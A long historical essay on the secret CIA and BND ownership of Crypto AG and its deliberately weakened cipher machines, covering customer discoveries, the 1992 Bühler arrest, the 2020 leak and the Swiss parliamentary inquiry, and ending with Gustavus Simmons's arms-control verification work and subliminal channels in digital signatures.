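The PX-1000Cr is direct evidence that the NSA designed a cipher with a longer key than its predecessor's but far less security, though Crypto AG's machines may have hidden their weaknesses better than this inexpensive device did. Users could avoid the weakened cipher by finding an original PX-1000. In 1986, Dutch supporters of the African National Congress wanted to communicate secretly with Nelson Mandela in prison. A man said to have developed the PX-1000 told them that the original had left the market because its encryption was too strong, and they found several of the old ones.

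### A key hidden in the transmission

The CSE-280, a Crypto AG voice encryptor of the early 1970s that ZfCh had helped to develop, had a cruder weakness. It turned speech into digital data and encrypted it, but it hid the key in the preamble, a short signal at the start of each transmission that allowed the receiving set to synchronise. Anyone who knew where to look could reconstruct the whole key without breaking the cipher. The CSE-280 is therefore an exception to the Washington Post's statement that the NSA did not program machines to reveal their keys, although the feature came from the Germans rather than the NSA.

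The direct approach was risky for the agencies because a customer could find the evidence by recording its own transmissions. Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's head of research and development, worked out how the device hid its key. In 1976 the Syrians, whose army used the CSE-280, noticed the problem too. Frutiger gave them a secure version, and the NSA could no longer read the traffic. Heinz Wagner, a former Siemens manager who had become Crypto AG's chief executive after training at the NSA, fired Frutiger on 10 March 1977.

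The CIA and the NSA were furious with Wagner for firing Frutiger, because they thought a resentful former employee was more dangerous than a disobedient current one. The NSA tried to find Frutiger another job without his knowledge.

Frutiger gave a different account in a Swiss newspaper interview in February 2020. He said that he had known about the operation and worked with the CIA and the NSA, then left by choice because his conscience troubled him. The minutes of a meeting at Motorola in August 1975 lend some support to his claim that he knew. They list him alongside Mackebee and a CIA officer, and Crypto Museum regards them as evidence that he was in on the secret. They do not show whether he resigned. He may have made the repair for the Syrians because he had turned against the operation, or simply because, as an engineer, he felt compelled to fix a broken cipher.

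### Complaints and readable repairs

Italy and Egypt discovered the weakness in the H-460 in 1976. Italy belonged to NATO, whose members were originally supposed to receive secure machines, but the NSA kept removing allies from the group that received them. By the late 1980s its targets included Spain, Greece, Italy, Turkey, Portugal and Belgium. The BND opposed selling readable machines to allies, and the two owners argued about it for years.

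Wagner calmed both customers and took the machines back. Dave Frasier, a cryptographer at the NSA, designed a replacement algorithm, which Crypto AG installed in 1977. Each country received its own variant, marked by an extra digit in the model number, such as H-4605. The surviving example has a hand-wired board whose tangle of thin insulated wires is very hard to trace. The new cipher was stronger, and a neighbouring country with the same model could not use its own machine to read a customer's messages. The NSA could still read them, but it needed much more computing power.

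The NSA was probably not the only agency to exploit the weakness in the H-460, which was meant for the United States and its partners. From about 1984, Cuban code-breakers seem to have been able to decipher at least some of the machine's traffic. In July 1988 they sent their analysis and decryption software to the Stasi, the East German secret police.

Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450, an encryption device for teleprinters with a similar algorithm. Frasier had a replacement ready that the NSA could still read. But Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who knew nothing about the owners, had designed changes that made the device impossible for the NSA to break. The two solutions led to a fierce dispute inside the company, and management sent the Egyptians the NSA's version.

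The agencies' repair came too late in Yugoslavia. In November 1978 officials in Belgrade showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how to break the MCC-314, a device that encrypted many channels at once and contained a readable ZfCh algorithm. Two NSA specialists flew to Frankfurt in December with a suitable repair, but learned that Crypto AG's engineers had already supplied their own. Frutiger had repaired the same model in 1974, after the Austrians and Yugoslavs found a weakness, so it is unclear why the Yugoslavs could still break it four years later.

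A customer's chance of getting a secure machine therefore depended on who did the repair. An engineer in Zug who did it without asking the agencies could make the machine secure, while the NSA only hid the weakness better. Customers found it hard to tell which kind of repair they had received, because they could confirm that their own attack no longer worked but could not rule out an attack they had never thought of.

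### Argentina finds the weakness

The most serious technical discovery came from inside the company in February 1979, when Spörndli found that 100 characters of known plaintext were enough to break the HC-500 series, which included the HC-570 and HC-520. He had probably just attended a seminar by the American mathematician Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Crypto AG had already sold more than 1,700 of these machines, and Peter Jenks, who designed the algorithm at the NSA, had expected it to last at least twenty years.

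Frasier again wrote a replacement. For the HC-520, it came on three memory chips, which a skilled engineer had to solder onto the circuit board in place of the old ones. The new version resisted Spörndli's attack, but it was also considerably harder for the NSA and ZfCh to break. They accepted this to keep customers.

In June the Argentine Navy found the weakness too and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Argentina's military government was then killing opponents by throwing them out of aircraft over the sea, and Wagner feared the same fate. He immediately offered the NSA's replacement, and the Argentines accepted it. They then asked Crypto AG to help them break their neighbours' messages and to promise not to tell those neighbours about the flaw. The CIA suspected that Frutiger had tipped off the Argentines but never proved it.

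The request helps explain why one customer's discovery did so little damage elsewhere. A government that had found a flaw in a widely sold machine could exploit it as long as other governments kept using the machine, so it had little reason to warn anyone.

Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer, was also asking questions. Wagner had hired her in 1978 after she had worked in radio astronomy in the United States, and the NSA warned at once that she was too bright not to discover the secret. She and Spörndli tested the company's products by attacking them, and she began to design strong algorithms of her own. One of them went into the HC-740, a data encryptor, and the NSA learned of it too late to prevent the production of fifty secure machines. Crypto AG sold those to banks, which the agencies did not regard as targets, and gave the rest an algorithm that the agencies could break.

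Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the West German government limited the company's technology. This explanation was believable and quietened them for a while. Spörndli later admitted that he had also stayed because he sometimes told himself it might be better if "the good guys" in the United States knew what dictators were saying to each other. He came to see this as a poor excuse.

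### The mathematician who could defend the algorithms

Wagner's explanation could not satisfy engineers who kept finding flaws. In 1979 the NSA also lost the two men who had designed most of its rigged algorithms, when Jenks left the agency and Frasier died. The agencies needed someone inside Crypto AG who understood the mathematics and had the standing to overrule the research department.

Swedish intelligence suggested Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor. He came to Munich in 1979 for what looked like job interviews with Crypto AG and Siemens. During a break, a BND officer asked whether he knew what ZfCh was. The officer then told him who really owned Crypto AG, and Widman agreed to help before he left the room.

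He became scientific adviser, reporting directly to Wagner. Every six weeks he met specialists from the NSA and ZfCh to agree on new designs, which he then gave to the engineers as his own work. The partners had also adopted rules for rigged algorithms. According to the BND history, a weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, easy to pass off as a mistake in implementation or use. The second rule also protected the company, because a customer who found an apparent mistake would ask for a correction and might well stay.

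Widman kept some independence from the agencies. If he did not want to produce a readable machine for a particular customer, he refused. He also insisted on sharing the technical secrets with Swedish intelligence.

His first big task was to replace the algorithm in the HC-500 series, because Frasier's repair had been a stopgap. The new version came out in 1981. According to Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-520*, it could withstand advanced known-plaintext attacks, and the basic key grew from 10 letters to 20. That raised the number of possible keys from about 2<sup>47</sup> to 2<sup>94</sup>. Yet the NSA and ZfCh could read the messages as easily as before.

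Widman was candid with customers about the old flaws. He told them that the algorithm dated from before his time and that he would now correct it. The first claim was true, and customers could see for themselves that the known attack no longer worked. The most difficult part of his job was explaining to colleagues why he had to rework the secure algorithms they had designed before he arrived.

In 1982 Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain and concluded that the British and Americans had been reading its messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told the Argentines that their enemies had probably broken the voice scramblers, one from Crypto AG and one from its American competitor Datotek. These used analogue technology, which specialists knew to be insecure. He insisted that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable. This was a bluff, but the Argentines accepted it after a long debate and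 kept buying, partly because what he said about the scramblers was true.

Accounts differ on how Britain got its intelligence. According to the CIA history, the Reagan administration passed it to London. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch Navy instead showed the British how to break both Datotek and Crypto AG equipment. If the museum is right, at least one country outside the ownership arrangement could exploit the weaknesses and share the method.

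### Where else could a customer go?

Export controls protected the hidden weakness in Crypto AG's machines by making it harder for unhappy customers to switch suppliers. Several threatened to switch. Chile said it would buy from Datotek, but Widman replied that Datotek would not be able to get an export licence. He could say this with confidence because the NSA had influence over the approval. He also promised Chile a stronger algorithm of its own, and it stayed.

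Egypt did leave Crypto AG, for the Austrian company Mils Electronic. Its experts suspected their machines, but when Widman questioned them they criticised features that had nothing to do with security, so he knew they were guessing. According to the leaked documents, Western intelligence controlled Mils too, although Crypto Museum doubts that this affected all Mils products, many of which used unbreakable one-time tape.

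Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other manufacturers, including Siemens, Philips, Motorola and Datotek, that the documents describe as under Western intelligence control. West German officials approached new companies and offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for products whose encrypted messages they could read. Klaus Timmann, who ran a small firm near Munich, agreed at once. The BND still planted an engineer in his company, and the engineer designed its algorithms for several years.

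In the 1980s Turkey wanted to order more NATO-approved Aroflex machines from Philips than it needed for NATO, and the NSA discovered that it planned to use the extra ones for diplomatic messages. Turkey turned down the alternative, a civilian version from Siemens, probably because it suspected a weakness. The NSA, Dutch intelligence and Philips then produced a special Aroflex for Turkey. It looked like the NATO machine but contained a modified version of the civilian one, which analysts could break with enough computing power.

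The real alternative to Crypto AG was Gretag, another Swiss company, which sold secure machines to the same governments. Its founder, Edgar Gretener, had refused to cooperate with the Americans in the 1950s. After his death the firm passed to Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss chemicals group, which repeatedly turned down American attempts to buy Gretag in the 1970s and 1980s. Crypto AG's HC-520 existed largely because Gretag had brought out a small portable machine, the Gretacoder 905, and the agencies wanted to offer customers a competing machine whose messages they could read.

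The agencies also competed in other ways. After Libya bought Gretag equipment and other countries threatened to follow, Crypto AG offered price cuts. A BND officer wrote in 2011 that there had also been smear campaigns against Gretag's products. These campaigns used buyers' fears about security, which should have made them suspicious of Crypto AG, to steer them away from machines that would have protected them. AT&T, the American telephone company, bought Gretag in 1991 at the CIA's urging.

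Bribery also helped sell the machines. According to the BND history, one Crypto AG executive travelled to Saudi Arabia with ten Rolex watches in his luggage. Sales did not always produce intelligence. Nigeria bought a large shipment, but after two years nothing readable had appeared. A company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their original packaging.

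### What the agencies could read

The agencies' own figures suggest that customers' discoveries did little lasting harm to the operation. They measure different things, and some describe only part of the traffic:

| Figure | What it is a percentage of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | All enciphered messages the NSA intercepted, by 1977 | Crypto Museum |
| 29% or less | The same, as the agencies estimated it would have been without Crypto AG | Crypto Museum |
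| 96% | Intercepted messages from electronic machines that the agencies had influenced, around 1980 | Crypto Museum |
| 82% | Intercepted messages from Hagelin's older mechanical machines, around 1980 | Crypto Museum |
| 50% | Intercepted CX-52 messages, around 1980 | Crypto Museum |
| 7% | Intercepted messages from new Gretag machines, around 1980 | Crypto Museum |
| About 40% | Foreign government messages the NSA decoded, at times including the 1980s, that came from Crypto AG machines | Daily Herald |

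Comparing 57% with 29% gives the best measure of the company's value, and implies that about half of what the NSA could read depended on Crypto AG. But the 29% is a guess by people with an interest in the operation's success. The 96% and 7% figures are more concrete because they describe two kinds of machine that governments used. They also show how much a customer stood to gain by choosing Gretag.

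Iranian messages provided the best intelligence. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA deciphered 19,000 of them in 1988, 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's total traffic. The Daily Herald text gives the same percentage but counts more than 19,000 intercepted messages over the whole 1980–1988 war with Iraq, so the percentage is safer to rely on than the annual number.

Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, recalled that President Carter often called to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting to American messages. The agency could answer about 85 per cent of the time, because Iran and Algeria, which was mediating, both used Crypto AG machines. In 1989 Vatican messages revealed that Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom American troops were hunting, had taken refuge in the papal embassy.

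By then university researchers had begun to study ciphers openly, and foreign governments were learning from them, so it was becoming harder to write an algorithm that would pass expert inspection but could still be broken. Some governments stopped relying on foreign suppliers altogether. Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq make its own equipment, and Crypto AG lost most of its market there. In 1987 the company failed to make a profit for the first time.

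The agencies could also give themselves away by using what they had learned. In April 1986 a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman in a West Berlin disco. President Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya and told the public that the Libyan embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the disco attack and then reported its success to Tripoli. Anyone listening could infer that the United States was deciphering Libya's messages. Iran knew that Libya shared its supplier, and that year the Iranians questioned a visiting Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, at length about the machines. He knew of nothing wrong with them, and Iran went on using them.

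## 1992 to 2021: an arrest, a leaked history and the Swiss inquiry

Hans Bühler, the salesman whom Iranian officials had questioned in 1986, flew to Tehran again on 14 March 1992. He was due home six days later but did not arrive. On 31 March the Swiss embassy told Crypto AG that Iran had arrested him, along with the company's local distributor, the distributor's brother-in-law and an Iranian officer. The accusations were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol.

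Bühler's arrest came closer than any other to exposing the operation, but it may have had nothing to do with cipher machines. According to Crypto Museum, the Iranians never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that they had probably seized Bühler to exchange him for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar, a former Iranian prime minister. However, Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* recounts that Bühler himself told reporters Iran suspected a backdoor in the machines.

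In September Iran set bail at $1 million, more than Crypto AG could raise in cash. The BND offered to pay if the CIA contributed half. The CIA agreed on 6 October, but the White House refused the next day because American policy was not to pay ransoms. The BND then paid the whole sum through the federal property administration that had handled the purchase of the company. Bühler landed in Zurich on 5 January 1993.

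He was traumatised and thought the company had done too little to free him. Crypto AG fired him that March, although its secret owners wanted to keep him close. He contacted almost everyone at the firm, as well as Peter Frutiger, the research chief who had lost his job in 1977. The company settled with him for 250,000 Swiss francs, but in March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind Crypto AG. The Zurich journalist Res Strehle published a book on the affair the same year.

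### What the police could establish

The Swiss federal police had already heard the accusation in 1977, when Frutiger told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and ordered weaknesses in machines meant for foreign customers. The police consulted the army's signals office, which recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. That took until 1982, when a neighbouring country provided one. The GPDel found that the office, after examining the machine, could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The office did notice that the circuitry differed from the description in the user documentation.

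This result is discouraging for any buyer state that hopes to settle its doubts by testing. The Swiss specialists had the machine and an insider's correct account of what was wrong with it.

In 1994 the police tried again, questioning Bühler a second time along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Two people described alleged manipulation, and the others knew only rumours. The police traced the ownership only as far as what they called a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. Crypto Museum reports that investigators also examined machines and found no evidence. According to the final report of 3 May 1995, the police had not identified the true owners. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, the police sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive findings, which it could have used to reassure its customers.

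The Swiss foreign intelligence service, then part of the military, had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. When the police asked, the service replied that it had no indication of foreign intelligence behind the company. The GPDel concluded that the service had put its intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans above law enforcement, a choice that only politicians had the authority to make.

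At least one politician may have known who owned Crypto AG. Georg Stucky, a member of parliament, had sat on the company's board since 1992, and the justice ministry pressed him to help identify the owners. According to the CIA history, the management told him who they were in the spring of 1994, and he told the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger. Stucky told the inquiry in 2020 that he had not known. Villiger thought he had talked to Stucky about the company but did not remember hearing who owned it. The GPDel could not establish what the two men had discussed.

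### The BND sells its half

The BND had left Crypto AG shortly before Bühler named it on television. The Germans had become nervous about exposure. The company's profits, which had once paid for other BND operations, had also disappeared, and the owners would soon have to put money in. The Germans' long-running dispute with the Americans over spying on European allies had worsened too.

In December 1993 the two agencies signed a memorandum ending the partnership. The CIA paid $12 million in advance and the rest after accountants valued the shares at $17.1 million. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994.

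The agencies disagree about what happened next. The CIA maintains that it kept its promise in the memorandum that Germany would continue to benefit from the intelligence. BND sources say that the Americans began "improving" algorithms so that the Germans could no longer break them, and that the BND could keep reading messages only with help from Swedish intelligence.

That help was organised through Maximator, a secret alliance of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France, named after a Bavarian beer. The Dutch professor Bart Jacobs revealed the alliance in April 2020. Its five members could keep breaking the Crypto AG ciphers that other nations used, so even a customer that had accepted the possibility of American eavesdropping underestimated how many governments were reading its messages.

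Kjell-Ove Widman, the mathematician who had defended the weak algorithms to customers and colleagues, retired in January 1995. He had thought joint ownership helped the two agencies keep each other honest, and he wondered what a single owner would do.

### The story in print

Parts of the secret had been at risk of exposure for years. Friedman left his papers to a library in Virginia, and James Bamford used Friedman's correspondence with Hagelin in a 1982 book about the NSA. The NSA promptly removed sensitive material from the library. That February, with Hagelin's consent, the CIA searched his study in Zug and took anything that linked him to Friedman or American intelligence.

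On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun, the local newspaper of many NSA employees, published a much fuller account. Its reporters named Nora Mackebee of the NSA, connected her to the cover firm Intercom Associates, and presented the minutes of the 1975 Motorola meeting she had attended. Crypto AG's chief executive, Michael Grupe, blamed "disgruntled employees" and called the rest "pure invention". The following year the German magazine Der Spiegel quoted a former employee under a pseudonym. The former employee said that Mackebee had insisted on particular algorithms and that the West German cipher service had supplied the algorithms for the company's voice encryptors.

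The Sun's reporters had most of the American side of the story right. Yet Crypto AG stayed in business until 2018.

### Why customers stayed

According to Miller's Washington Post report, about half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, suspended or cancelled contracts with Crypto AG after the publicity of the 1990s, while Iran soon resumed buying. The company's survival is weaker evidence of customer loyalty than it seems, because by 1995 it was struggling and the CIA was covertly channelling money to it through Swiss banks. But Swiss intelligence was exploiting weak machines in the 2000s, so some governments were certainly still using them.

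Grupe's denials gained credibility mainly because the Swiss police had investigated and proved nothing, and because many of the accusers had lost their jobs at the company. Foreign cipher bureaus could have tried to check the machines themselves, but most had few mathematicians and little computing power, and even the Swiss army's specialists had failed to reach a verdict. The best explanation for how customers acted in the first years after the Sun's report seems to be that they could not confirm the allegation and the machines appeared to work.

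Changing suppliers was also expensive. A foreign ministry would have had to replace the machines in every embassy, retrain the clerks, and run two incompatible systems during the change. That could easily delay a decision for several years, but it can hardly explain a delay of two decades, because most customers would have had to replace ageing equipment in that time anyway.

The operation lasted as long as it did partly because of individuals, above all Widman, who persuaded Argentina and others to stay. But he had retired eleven months before the Sun published its story, so his skill better explains how the operation stayed secret through the 1980s than how it survived the press coverage.

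Governments that wanted to stop buying from Crypto AG had few good alternatives. In 2007 the GPDel learned from an official fact sheet that many manufacturers deliberately weakened machines for certain customers, and that American intelligence and some allied services were behind this. The GPDel's inquiry also found that a second Swiss manufacturer, which it did not name, had sold insecure devices to the federal government, including its intelligence services, and to two large companies. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified the firm as Omnisec, a competitor of Crypto AG with roots in Gretag, which had once been the real alternative.

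The agencies lost so little when a customer left because competitors' machines were compromised too. That would also explain why customers stayed, but only if they suspected the whole market, as some may have. The OWP's *The Crypto AG Scandal and the Question of Swiss Neutrality* argues that the affair was barely a scandal for many governments, because they had long suspected American influence. A state that mainly feared its neighbours might reasonably have accepted a machine that only Washington could read. But it could not know who else had learned the method, as Cuba's success against the H-460 and the existence of Maximator show.

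### The leak of 2020

The journalists who exposed the operation in February 2020 had spent more than two years on the story, with help from historians, a Dutch radio programme and the two researchers who run Crypto Museum. They relied on a CIA history, *MINERVA – A History*, which American intelligence officials wrote after 2000 with contributions from BND representatives. The BND received a copy around 2005. The journalists also obtained German papers, including an oral history by participants.

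These accounts were written by the intelligence services that benefited from the operation. The CIA itself called it "the intelligence coup of the century", and officials recording their service's greatest success had little reason to dwell on messages they could not read or customers they had lost. The journalists published only selected passages of the nearly hundred-page document, so outsiders cannot check most of its figures in context. The document also ends in 1995, so the CIA's 24 years as sole owner are almost undocumented.

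The central claims nevertheless rest on more than the agencies' word. The GPDel obtained the CIA history from Swiss intelligence and had no doubt that it was authentic. It found many passages about Switzerland vague and some details demonstrably wrong, but thought the CIA's historians had reported events as well as they could. The Swiss service's own files independently confirmed the ownership and the weak machines. Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, also publicly confirmed the operation. The evidence is therefore very strong on who owned Crypto AG and what it sold, but weaker on how much intelligence the operation produced.

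The governments whose messages the agencies had read said almost nothing. Swissinfo suggests that any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence.

### What Swiss intelligence did with the secret

The Swiss government had already appointed a former federal judge, Niklaus Oberholzer, to investigate. The GPDel took over the inquiry within weeks, questioned 32 current and former officials, and reported in November 2020. Oberholzer's own report of roughly 90 pages remained secret.

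The inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had itself benefited from the operation. From 1993 the foreign intelligence service collected customer lists and technical details so that it could break the weak ciphers itself, at first without the owners' knowledge. After the service became a civilian agency in 2001, its director wanted a dependable supply of information, which required American consent, and the Americans agreed. According to Swissinfo, Switzerland could read the traffic from 2002. The army was meanwhile building a satellite interception system, Onyx, which became fully operational in 2006 and gave the codebreakers more foreign messages to decrypt.

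The GPDel knew of specific cases in which this had greatly helped the Swiss authorities. Philippe Bauer, one of its members, called it a service to the country. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that it was especially useful when Libya was holding Swiss hostages. Knowing about the weak algorithms also helped Switzerland check the machines it bought for itself.

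The head of the intelligence service shared the secret with only one or two colleagues and did not tell his military superiors or the minister. In 2017 the director of the successor agency, Markus Seiler, refused to accept a written note about it. The next permanent director, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, ordered a review in 2019 and told the defence minister, Viola Amherd, on 19 August. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, learned of it in November, a quarter of a century after the intelligence service had found out.

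Much of the documentary evidence survived by luck. Intelligence officials had stored the relevant files in a converted wartime bunker, and Gaudin learned of this archive only after more than a year in office. Between 2011 and 2014 the agency had broken the rules by destroying other papers from its dealings with foreign partners. The GPDel was satisfied that it had enough material to reach a judgement but could not guarantee that the police files were complete.

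The Swiss inquiry concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG had done, because the Swiss intelligence service and the Americans had acted by mutual agreement. It also concluded that the cooperation had been legal. Balthasar Glättli of the Green Party spoke of "banana republic behaviour".

### Export controls aimed at the wrong problem

The owners had broken up Crypto AG in 2018. Crypto International, a Swedish-owned company with no reported intelligence ties, took over the foreign business, and another successor, TCG Legacy, also held export licences. On 20 December 2019, with press reports expected soon, the economics minister had both firms' general licences suspended. The GPDel called the suspension unlawful and thought the ministry was trying to avoid bad publicity, since officials had granted one of the licences only 17 days earlier.

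In February 2020 the export-control office filed a criminal complaint, arguing that Crypto AG had made incomplete declarations when it exported rigged machines. Police secured nearly 400 devices from the successor firms. The Federal Council then postponed decisions on 15 export applications until the prosecutors had finished.

The prosecutors dropped the case on 8 December. They accepted that Crypto AG's machines had weaknesses that intelligence services that knew of them could exploit. But they reasoned that, since Swiss intelligence was involved, those responsible for the exports must have believed them to be legal. On 30 December the export-control office approved every pending application. By then Crypto International had already had to scale back its work in Switzerland.

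The complaint failed partly because export law had never addressed the harm in question. Swiss rules require a licence for strong encryption, to keep powerful technology out of the wrong hands, but not for weak encryption. The office tried to get round this by treating a weak cipher machine as a codebreaking device, which does require a licence. The GPDel pointed out that a weak cipher machine does not help its buyer break codes, since the weakness only helps other people read the buyer's messages.

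Officials could not have protected buyers by inspecting the machines either. The federal cybersecurity delegate advised in March 2020 that checks before export would take a lot of time and would probably not produce reliable conclusions. The checks were unrealistic without the army's cryptologists, whom the defence ministry declined to provide.

### Neutrality as a guarantee

Whether Switzerland also violated its neutrality depends on whether one means its obligations under the law of neutrality or under neutrality policy. The law governs a neutral state's conduct towards countries at war, while the policy is broader and covers what a state does in peacetime to make its neutrality believable.

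Oliver Diggelmann, an international lawyer in Zurich, told Swissinfo that the affair clearly violated the law because Switzerland had acted as America's helper against potential enemies. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question arose only if the authorities knew, and it turned out that some of them did. A later legal study, *Operation Rubicon: An Assessment with Regard to Switzerland's Duties under the Law of Neutrality* (2023), calls a violation unlikely unless Crypto AG supplied or serviced rigged machines for Yugoslavia around the Kosovo war of 1999, or for Iraq around the invasion of 2003. Sassòli (2021), in *Die schweizerische Neutralität und der Fall Crypto AG*, judged that the secret services' conduct went against neutrality policy because it seriously endangered Switzerland's credibility and predictability.

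In its reply to the GPDel on 26 May 2021, the Federal Council rejected much of the criticism. It saw no breach of the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality, because the article in question concerns restrictions that a state imposes on countries at war. It also said the affair had not damaged Switzerland's credibility abroad, since hardly any foreign government had reacted. The lack of reaction is weak evidence if those governments kept quiet out of embarrassment.

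For a foreign buyer, the ordinary law on espionage matters more than the Hague Convention. Spying on other states from Swiss soil can be a crime. But the GPDel explained that it is lawful for a foreign agency to use a Swiss company to gather information abroad if it does so together with Swiss intelligence. The law therefore protects foreign customers least when their supplier's own government is involved. Neither the GPDel nor the Federal Council proposed to change this. The GPDel wanted ministers to be informed of such operations and to decide which ones needed government approval. The Federal Council accepted the general idea and promised criteria covering any intelligence activity of political importance.

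The Federal Council was more cautious about how far even Switzerland could rely on a supplier because it was Swiss. The GPDel had recommended buying encryption only from domestic suppliers, and the government replied that it would do so as far as possible. Officials already used iPhones, whose maker they could not control, and foreign companies supplied all the encryption for the two lower levels of classified information. Only one Swiss-controlled firm still offered encryption products, and no contract could stop its owners from selling the firm to foreigners. A Swiss manufacturer with branches abroad might also have to cooperate with the authorities there under local law, and the government gave the United States, China and France as examples.

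## From the late 1970s: arms-control monitors that neither rival would take on trust

Crypto AG's customers did not know that foreign intelligence services had influenced the design of their equipment, whereas arms-control negotiators assume such involvement from the start. When one nuclear power lets another put instruments on its territory, the instruments have to be useful even though each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

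In treaty monitoring, the host is the party that owns the monitored site, and the inspector is the party that receives the data. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Americans during the Cold War saw promises to disarm without adequate controls as empty gestures, while the Soviets saw attempts to verify military activities before any disarmament as espionage.

In June 1978, during talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States proposed putting fifteen seismic stations on Soviet soil to detect underground explosions. The host of such a station could feed it false data or alter its readings on the way out, so the inspector wants proof that every reading comes from the real sensor. The host, in turn, wants to be able to read all of the roughly 100 million bits a day that the foreign equipment sends out of its territory.

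### Proving that a message is genuine without hiding it

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this conflict for nearly two decades. Encryption was the obvious starting point because it can prove where a message came from as well as hide it. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) gave the example of a 48-bit reading followed by sixteen zeros. The sensor encrypts all 64 bits as one block, and the inspector decrypts the block and checks for the zeros. A forger without the key can only guess. Of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible blocks, 2<sup>48</sup> decrypt to a block ending in sixteen zeros, so a guess has a 1 in 2<sup>16</sup>, or 1 in 65,536, chance of success.

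Encrypting the readings satisfies the inspector, but the host can't read them and so can't rule out that the box is reporting troop movements. Sending them unencrypted would reassure the host, but then anyone could have changed the numbers before they reached the inspector.

If the cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, a host given the key could forge messages. The inspector could instead hand over each key just after the message has gone out, but the host would then learn too late whether the message contained anything it should not have.

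Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, offered a solution because it uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt. The sensor encrypts each message with a key that only the inspector's side knows. The host holds the matching decryption key, so it can check that each message contains only the agreed reading before forwarding it, but it cannot create a valid message itself. Simmons called this arrangement message authentication without secrecy, and it seemed to give both parties what they needed.

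### Two valid ciphertexts and one hidden bit

Simmons then found a flaw in it. The host's check confirms that a ciphertext decrypts to the right message, but doesn't rule out other ciphertexts that would decrypt to the same message.

Suppose the algorithm secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's single decryption key decrypts messages encrypted with either. The sensor uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the expected reading and lets it through. The inspector also decrypts it, then re-encrypts the reading with each key to see which one produces the ciphertext that arrived. This gives the inspector one bit that the host never saw. With four keys the sensor can hide two bits, and with 1,024 it can hide ten. Simmons introduced this subliminal channel in 1983 with a story about two prisoners who plan an escape through messages that the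 warden reads and delivers.

In this version, hiding bits weakens the protection against forgery. In Simmons's example, a sensor that hides ten bits has only six of its sixteen check bits left, so a random forgery has a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding. Digital signatures avoid this loss of protection. A signature is a short addition to a readable message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check.

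One of the schemes Simmons examined came from the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. The signer publishes a prime *p*, a base *w*, and *k* = *w*<sup>*u*</sup> mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. The number *u* stays secret. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, calculates *x* = *w*<sup>*r*</sup> mod *p*, and finds the *y* that satisfies

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

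The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check that *k*<sup>*x*</sup>*x*<sup>*y*</sup> and *w*<sup>*m*</sup> leave the same remainder, since both equal *w*<sup>*ux* + *ry*</sup>.

Small numbers make the problem visible. Let *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 7, so that *k* = 17, and let the message be 2. Two different choices of *r* give two different signatures, and both are valid:

| Signer's choice of *r* | Signature (*x*, *y*) | 17<sup>*x*</sup>*x*<sup>*y*</sup> mod 23 | 5<sup>2</sup> mod 23 |
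|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (11, 21) | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | (19, 3) | 2 | 2 |

An inspector who knows that *u* is 7 can recover *r* from the signature. For the signature (19, 3), the equation becomes 2 = 133 + 3*r* (mod 22), which simplifies to 3*r* = 1 (mod 22). So *r* is 15, because 3 × 15 is 45, one more than twice 22. The device can therefore choose *r* as its hidden message instead of picking it at random. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long, and a host that does not know *u* cannot recover *r* or tell whether it was random. Simmons calculated that the hidden message could be as long as the open one, with no loss of protection against forgery.

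### A thousand silos

The discovery grew out of a proposal for counting missiles. In 1978, Simmons recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The cryptographer Ross Anderson explains in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, that giant trucks would shuffle 100 missiles around the field, and observers could not tell a loaded truck from an empty one. The Soviets would have had to hit all 1,000 silos to destroy the missiles in a surprise attack.

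Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor package that detected whether a missile was present and signed that one-bit answer. An American facility would relay the signed answers to Moscow. The Soviets could then count the "missile" answers and confirm that there were no more than 100 missiles.

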